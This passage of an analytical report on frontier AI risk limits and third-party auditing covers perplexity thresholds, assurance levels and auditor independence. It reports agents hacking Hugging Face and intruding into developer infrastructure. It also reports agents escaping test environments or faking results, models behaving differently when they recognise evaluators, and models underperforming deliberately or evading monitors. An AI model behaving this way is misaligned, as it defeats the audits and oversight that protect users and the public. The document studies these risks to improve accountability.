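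Wasil and colleagues give examples of the first kind. In their table, a regulator would accept a 1 in 100,000 risk that AI-enabled biological weapons cause a major global security threat, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of an economic shock that society had not prepared for. They present the numbers only as illustrations, and they don't specify in the table whether the numbers apply to a year, a model or a company. The distinction matters because ten developers that each used up a yearly allowance of 1 in 100,000 would together create a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, or close to 1 in 100 over a century.

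A regulator could also limit expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity. If an attack that would kill a million people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, its expected toll is ten deaths a year. By this measure, the attack is no worse than a product that reliably kills ten people every year, but many people would regard the attack as much worse because a society may not recover from it. A regulator could account for that view by setting a separate limit on the risk of very large disasters.

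The main difficulty with a numerical limit on risk is measuring whether a model stays within it. Suppose 20 groups a year would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. To keep the added yearly risk below 1 in 100,000, the model could raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 2 million. If there are actually 200 groups, that limit falls to 1 in 20 million. No experiment can detect such small differences, and intelligence agencies may not know the number of groups to within a factor of ten.

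Capability is easier to test than risk. An auditor can give untrained volunteers a laboratory task, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups' results. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommended setting a risk limit first, deriving a capability limit from it, and basing most decisions on the capability limit until risk estimates improve. This is a sound compromise as long as the developer publishes the reasoning that connects the two limits. The developer would also have to revisit that reasoning as other technology improves.

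In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought together people from government, industry, universities and civil society to start developing common risk tiers for advanced AI. Shared tiers would let an auditor compare one developer's "high" risk with another's. The organisers concluded that a complete standard would need further work.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

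Late in 2026 the leaders of two frontier developers argued in public over perplexity, a number that might serve as a capability limit. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for good results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so a lower figure means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

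Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed "common limits" that would depend on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He expects powerful new abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know which ones. This uncertainty is an argument for using a general measure alongside tests for particular dangers.

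Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted every developer to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe a penalty.

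Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected that loss does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. They come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability on which higher is better.

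| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In OpenAI's own figures, the measure also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was much more capable (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

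Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the limit. He said a company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that could never write the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company might also have an honest reason for a training change that worsens the number. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the company had hidden.

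Companies are also hard to compare. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a common limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance suddenly once it was relaxed. They still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and could be improved later.

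Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also measure the finished model's general ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants independent auditors inside the laboratories to verify the results.

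Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence against using loss by itself, but Pachocki had never proposed that. A combination of the two men's measures would be much harder to game than either measure alone. A developer could lower Kaplan's general score by training a model to do badly on the tests in the index, and Anthropic calculated the scores in his comparison. Both men also work for companies that the limit would bind. Their measurements could help an independent standard setter, but even with a perfect capability score, it would still have to decide how much danger to allow.

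### Who may choose the number

Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit. Engineers can estimate how many more people will die if cars go faster, but their training does not equip them to decide how many deaths a shorter journey is worth. Setting δ for the grid involves the same kind of choice. If operators see 200,000 recommendations a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 permits 20 dangerous ones. Researchers can measure how often engineers make such mistakes now, which would be a useful comparison. Whether the AI should match the engineers or do ten times better depends on what people want from their electricity supply and who would get hurt.

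Some choices that look technical are also judgements about acceptable risk. Raising the grid test from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number of failure-free trials required from 30,000 to about 46,000. The supplier pays for the extra trials, but line workers bear the risk if the auditor skips them. Setting ε also involves a judgement about risk, because leaving a hazard out of the test means accepting it. Whoever sets p should therefore also approve the confidence level and the test conditions.

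Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits on risk. Altman and Brockman also say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Levy and Perl call for public deliberation on each high-risk use, and international standards bodies would then turn the agreed limits into technical standards.

In a democracy, an elected legislature has the strongest claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. It can state the level of protection it wants in words that voters understand, then leave the number to a regulator that must publish a draft, hear from the people at risk and defend its reasons in court. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which set the reactor limits, works roughly this way. Engineers and companies would still play an important part, because a legislature that knew nothing about costs or measurement might demand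 a limit that no one could test.

This arrangement works for a power grid, where most people at risk live under the government that sets the limit. It is weaker for a model that could help start an epidemic. An American regulator might accept a 1 in 100,000 risk on behalf of American voters, but people in Kenya or Brazil would also face the disease, and they have no vote. Only an agreement between governments could give them a say.

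## What a frontier AI auditor would check, and with what access

A legislature that sets a limit on risk still has to find out whether developers stay within it, and the companies hold most of the evidence. The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues is a detailed plan for giving outsiders access to that evidence. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the work. Under the plan, auditors would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

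The plan covers companies that train the most capable models or greatly extend them. It does not cover companies that only build products on those models, such as the maker of the school tutor. Brundage and colleagues argue that nobody could fully trust an audit of such a product without an audit of the underlying model. Little of the plan applies to models whose weights anyone can download.

### Four kinds of risk

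Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud;
- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent that permanently deletes important files or resists human control;
- failures of information security, including theft of a model's weights or of users' data;
- "emergent social phenomena", meaning harms that grow out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

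California's and New York's laws on frontier developers leave out the social harms. Brundage and colleagues compared their list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those whose harm was not very significant. The researchers themselves judged which harms were significant, which makes this result weaker support for the list. They also chose to leave out slow changes in society, such as the loss of skills as people hand more of their thinking to AI.

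### Why the model is not enough

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and give several examples. The auditor may test the company's best-known chatbot and miss a riskier model that only employees use. The company may also loosen a filter or give the chatbot a new tool after the test, without changing the model itself.

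Parts that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still help with it when software links many smaller steps together. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use. A company may also guard its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed, in which case a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers.

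Auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making. Records of hardware use can reveal a large training run that the company didn't disclose. Auditors can also learn from interviews that managers press the safety team to approve releases early.

Findings about a whole developer are useful alongside product audits, although Kalkar and colleagues reject them. An audit of an AI tutor would help a school choose one, but a government worried about stolen model weights needs to know about the company. However, a developer could misuse a good report on its security to advertise the tutor.

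### From the contract to the final report

Suppose a developer claims that its newest model cannot break into a well-defended computer network, and that it never releases a model before its safety team has tested for this. An audit of these claims begins with a contract that sets the audit's scope and each side's duties. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down the questions, the measurements and what would count as a pass. The auditor chooses the methods and can widen the audit if they find something unexpected.

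The auditor then reads the safety case, the release checklist, the records of decisions and the reports of past incidents. The dates on these documents show whether the test came before the approval. Interviews with staff in several departments show whether people follow the written procedure when a deadline is close. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

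The auditor reruns some of the developer's own cyberattack tests on the model and has experts attack it in ways the developer did not choose. The auditor also needs a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, to see what an attacker could do after getting past them. The developer must not watch these tests or train on the questions. The auditor can hide marked text among the questions, so that if a later model reproduces the text, it shows that the developer trained on them. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one customers use.

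Security specialists try to break into the company's systems and look for ways an employee could steal the weights. The company may hire these specialists separately, but the lead auditor has to see their results.

Next the company receives a draft of the report. It can correct factual errors and offer evidence the auditor missed, and an arbitrator settles disputes that would otherwise delay the report. The auditor keeps the company's replies on record and, where appropriate, includes them in the final version. This is more open than the PCAOB's confidential process for disputed findings. If the company has refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the missing evidence was unfavourable, which is harsher than the verdict of "insufficient evidence" that Kalkar and colleagues would allow.

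The final report states what the auditor did and did not examine, how much confidence the conclusions deserve and what the company should fix. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full text. The public gets a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

If an auditor finds no dangerous ability in a model, that is weak evidence after three weeks of tests through a customer's interface and much stronger evidence after three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far to trust an auditor's conclusion.

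| Level | Access and time | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could justify | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an interface, some safeguards switched off, a few internal documents and interviews; weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
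| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the inner workings of the main systems, samples of training records, safety cases, staff in several departments; months | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Every model in full, any process or decision, constant monitoring; several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no hidden training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
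| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams; continuous | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | The company is obeying an agreed restriction, even if it has tried to evade it | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps in a company's paperwork. Some other fields would not count it as an audit. An AAL-2 auditor can also catch carelessness and tell when a company reports only its best results, but would probably miss a secret training run.

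At AAL-3, the auditor no longer assumes that the company is honest. The company cannot pay for the audit directly, and an oversight body can inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 borrows from how arms control treaties are verified. Brundage and colleagues think that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

An audit's assurance level indicates how much confidence to place in its findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. If the levels catch on, companies will be tempted to advertise the level of their audit without disclosing what it found.

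In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only AAL-1 was ready for use. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors agreed on standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommended AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. Auditors now have enough experience inside companies to make AAL-2 look practical, but the best-known assessments of 2026 have covered only parts of it.

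### What real assessors have had

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They worked under private contracts, and some developers did not name them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, says its members may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer therefore decides when assessors start and how much they see.

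Government bodies have done better. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. In some of these tests, the testers could read internal documents and the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of them work at METR. In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR looked at whole companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and all four gave it access.

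OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation in August, for which the three worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The investigators focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI ran its own investigation.

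This was deeper access than most evaluators get, but a six-day visit about one week's events is much less than a full AAL-2 audit. It couldn't establish, for example, whether OpenAI follows its release procedures. The investigators did state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Every auditor could easily include such a statement, and readers would learn a lot if it were missing.

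The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for outside experts to also be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. METR had already recorded 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

Anthropic's September offer to host evaluators would go further than a six-day visit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving them the right to publish. Anthropic could still redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the arrangement would create meaningful oversight. An auditor under the AVERI plan would have a stronger position, because an arbitrator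 or a standards body would settle disputes over redactions.

### When a finding expires

Under the AVERI plan, findings would lapse automatically when their stated conditions change, including the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it.

Some parts of a company change faster than others, so some audit findings go out of date sooner. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full review of management and safety culture once or twice a year, and an extra review after each major training run, release or serious incident, with automated monitoring in between. If the developer in the earlier example loosened the filter that blocks cyberattack requests, the finding about the filter would lapse that day, but the finding that the company has a sound release procedure could stand until the next review.

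It is hard to decide which changes matter. Some developers adjust their systems so often that a strict rule would leave them without a valid finding for most of the year, but a loose rule would miss important changes. Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no agreed threshold. They propose that companies warn auditors of planned changes, but auditors also need a way to detect changes that companies don't mention. An outsider may be able to tell that a model's weights have changed by comparing its answers with a stored statistical fingerprint. Researchers have hardly studied whether this method also detects changes to filters or hidden instructions.

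### Who would check the auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors under a White House agreement on AI. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to oversee the auditors. It would accredit them, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Government would have final approval of its standards.

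An oversight body could inspect auditors in part by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access. This would avoid a weakness in how accounting auditors are inspected, where inspectors see the auditor's files but not the client's books. But it would be expensive, and developers would have to open their most sensitive systems twice.

Several governments would appoint and remove the body's board members, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the seats. It makes sense not to depend on one government after the PCAOB's recent troubles, but American lawmakers may not want foreign governments choosing the people who oversee American companies. The body would take years to create. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want developers, investors, insurers and philanthropists to fund public reports on the quality of audits, published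 at least quarterly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a different body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

### Too few auditors and immature tests

Demand for auditors is growing quickly. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand.

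Under the AVERI plan, a lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists in fields such as biological weapons or network security. Academics could train as auditors and earn extra income. People who had recently left a developer could do narrow technical jobs but not lead an audit. Lead auditors could not directly hold shares in the company being audited. Limited legal protection would reassure small firms worried that a developer could sue them over an honest report. These steps would help with AAL-1 and AAL-2. But for AAL-3, auditors would have to follow every major training run for years, and few people outside the developers have ever managed such a run.

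More people would not be enough if their tests were poor. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Brundage and colleagues also say that no detailed, widely accepted criteria for a frontier audit exist yet. Records can show whether a company ran a test before a release, but it is much harder to tell whether the test would have revealed the danger.

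### Models that recognise a test

In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the models adapted their behaviour to the person. When the person appeared to work for an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. These effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not, so an auditor is less likely to notice when a model has recognised them.

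Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when nothing indicates that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so an auditor needs records of ordinary use to check whether a model behaves as it did in testing, and staged tests to explore dangers that no user has yet encountered.

At AAL-2 and above, auditors could also examine a model's inner workings for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Brundage and colleagues wrote that there seemed to be "at least a few months" before models could undermine an audit with very sophisticated schemes. That was almost a year ago, so auditors can no longer count on that margin. A clean result from conversations alone should now count as weaker evidence than it did in January.

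### Secrets and friendships

Giving an auditor more access increases what the auditor could leak. Stolen weights could help a rival or a hostile government, and even a set of questions about biological weapons may contain information that should stay private. To limit this risk, auditors could work on monitored computers at the developer's offices, and the developer could divide the most sensitive material among several people. Engineers have also built systems that let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried one, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

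Auditors who work at the developer's offices may also lose their independence. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and join the Friday drinks become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues nevertheless suggest embedded auditors as one way to monitor developers, because American regulators already place inspectors in nuclear plants and large banks. They also want waiting periods before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. Rotating the embedded auditors, as accounting firms rotate lead partners, would also be sensible.

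Some evaluators also cannot do their work unless they stay on good terms with developers. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence. The same loss would threaten an organisation whose whole business was auditing frontier developers.

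### Checklists and judgement

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), warned in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) that vague terms encourage "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. In its guidance, CDT (2025) asks auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined, and not to let specific questions crowd out a broader inquiry.

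Brundage and colleagues try to avoid box-ticking by fixing the goals of an audit and keeping the methods flexible. Auditors would set their own measures of success, and experts would have time to attack a model without a script. This freedom is hard to reconcile with the rule that auditors write down their plan in advance. An auditor who changes the plan halfway through could be following a real lead or dropping a test that the client was about to fail. Recording each change and its reason would let an inspector tell the difference later.

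### The eight conditions and the power to act

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) lists eight conditions that outside assessment must meet to be effective. It warns that a poorly designed scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

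The AVERI plan deals well with overlooked sources of risk, because its auditors examine internal models, security and management as well as the public product. It covers everyday harms only partly. It includes emotional dependence and privacy, but it does not list discrimination as an example of any of its four kinds of risk, and it would not cover an employer who used a model to sort job applications.

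Brundage and colleagues say that giving companies a broad shield from lawsuits in exchange for a shallow audit would make things worse for almost everyone. CDT also worries that audit rules could keep new competitors out. A $600,000 AAL-1 audit would be a minor expense for a company that trains frontier models, so CDT's objection is stronger against certifying small firms' products than against the AVERI plan.

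The plan is weakest on what follows a bad report. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Brundage and colleagues accept that audits cannot replace regulation. They want governments to require audits of the AI they buy for uses such as health and defence, and hope that insurers and business customers will add pressure. They do not settle on a general legal requirement, and note that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards to audit against. A developer that sold nothing to the government could still release a model after a damning audit.

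## The Gujarat experiment and other evidence on who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to write a damning report. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers changed how factories got their auditors and measured the effects on audits and pollution.

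### How the old system worked

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the air and water, and send the results to the regulator. The scheme had formal safeguards: audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

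Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

To check the auditors' readings, the researchers had engineering colleges take unannounced readings at the same points soon after the auditors' visits. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors seem to have chosen figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

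### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the findings;
- engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning;
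- in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The auditors' figures moved much closer to the colleges' figures.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Auditors | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | about 85% | about 56% |
| New system | about 67% | about 62% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some auditors kept cheating. Auditors' readings for smoke particles still fell just under the limit 39% of the time, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

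In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The new system therefore did not work just by attracting more honest firms.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. If AI developers faced no such penalties, the same four changes might produce accurate reports that the developers could ignore.

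### What the trial cannot separate

Because every plant in the new system got the whole package, nobody can tell how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved alone. Paying auditors for accuracy began a year after the other changes, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reporting further, but that finding does not come from a randomized comparison.

They argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor still has to cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the work. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take bribes. If plants can choose their auditors, those known for leniency will still win business, even when somebody checks their readings. This reasoning is convincing, but the trial did not test it.

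Higher pay is unlikely to explain the whole result. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000, so an auditor who switched from inventing readings to actually taking them would usually have earned slightly less.

### The websites that bought a privacy seal

Gujarat's plants had to be audited, but most AI certificates are voluntary, so the companies that apply may not be typical. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied TRUSTe, which sold websites a seal certifying their privacy practices. It examined about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and tested for spyware by installing any programs the site offered. By this measure, 5.4% of the 924 sites with the seal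 were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. One seal holder made advertising software that reinstalled itself after users removed it, sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful site had to change something first. But a certifier can reject that many applicants and still certify a bad group if bad sites are more eager to apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured behaviour that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

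Selection and conflict of interest both help to explain the result, and they need different remedies. Selection affects who applies: dubious sites had a lot to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of themselves. Even an honest certifier would attract such sites if its standard were easy to meet. Conflict of interest can also change how a certifier treats the companies that apply. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal and lost that income if it refused one. It revoked two certificates in ten years. Users sent it 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, and it concluded that none of them required a site to change anything.

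Making certification compulsory by law addresses the selection problem, but Gujarat shows that certifiers can still have a conflict of interest. Paying them from a central fund addresses that conflict, though bad companies can still seek out a seal that is easy to get.

### Ratings that banks paid for

Selection can also work the other way, when the client chooses among assessors, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Suppose three agencies grade the same security and differ slightly. If the bank publishes only the highest grade, the public sees a grade that is too generous, even though every agency was honest. A developer that tried several AI auditors and published only the most favorable report would mislead people in the same way.

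There is evidence that rating agencies skewed their opinions too. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-minded team that rated them, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. In another 2011 study, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

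This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that affect their ratings. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. That protects an agency's fee if an issuer dislikes the grade, but the issuer can still take its next contract elsewhere.

### Six large clients

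On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies training and deploying frontier models should have an external auditor or evaluator assess their controls. The accord is voluntary, and Desai objects that it does not specify what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Each company can therefore hire and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did.

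An AI auditor could easily face more pressure to please its clients than the Gujarat auditors did. An audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 plants a year, so it could afford to lose one. An AI auditor with three frontier developers as clients might lose a third of its income by offending one of them, and the other two would probably hear about it. A shortage of auditors gives them some bargaining power, but only if developers are required to have an audit. Under a voluntary accord, a developer that can't find an agreeable auditor can postpone the audit.

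More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. These rules are sensible, but an auditor on a flat fee could follow all of them and still want the developer to renew its contract. The letter also calls for several evaluators at each company, free to publish their disagreements. This would probably help more, because a developer would find it hard to hide the harshest report if the other evaluators could mention it.

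### Ways to choose and pay an auditor

Random assignment has the best evidence behind it, though the Gujarat experiment tested it only as part of a package of reforms. It would be less random in AI. If there were five accredited auditors, but two lacked the biological expertise an audit needs and a third had recently advised the developer, the draw would be between two firms that the developer probably knows well. Random assignment would still be worthwhile, because the developer could not drop an auditor after a bad report.

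Pooled fees stop money passing directly from client to auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that an independent non-profit would run with advice from industry and civil society. To qualify, assessors would need good security and a record of testing AI systems for weaknesses. The fund would not achieve much if developers still chose their assessors, since assessors would keep trying to win their business, so whoever holds the money should also appoint the assessors.

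A fixed term can be a minimum, during which the client may not dismiss its auditor, or a maximum, meant to keep the two from becoming too close. A minimum protects the auditor only until renewal approaches. Gujarat already had a three-year maximum, and auditors falsified readings anyway, perhaps because a firm that had to leave one plant needed another to hire it. When Congress reformed accounting after Enron's collapse, three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. In AI, a short maximum would also remove auditors just as they had learned how a complicated company works. A single term of perhaps five years, with no early dismissal and no renewal, would be a better compromise.

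Cooling-off periods, which are part of the AVERI plan, address another temptation for auditors, the prospect of a well-paid job at the developer. The Gujarat trial offers no evidence on them. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, and a long wait would keep them out of auditing when it most needs them. Brundage and colleagues would also require disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor.

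Public funding removes the commercial client. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine cases from high-risk industries. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated, as in the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could examine management and security, and test models from the outside.

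Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. They studied how industries divide the work and did not measure which division produces the best audits, so their comparison only modestly supports public auditing. Still, a public body that is slow to hire can cope with half a dozen developers more easily than with thousands of small firms. The main weakness of a public auditor is that a new government can cut its budget.

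### The clearinghouse proposal

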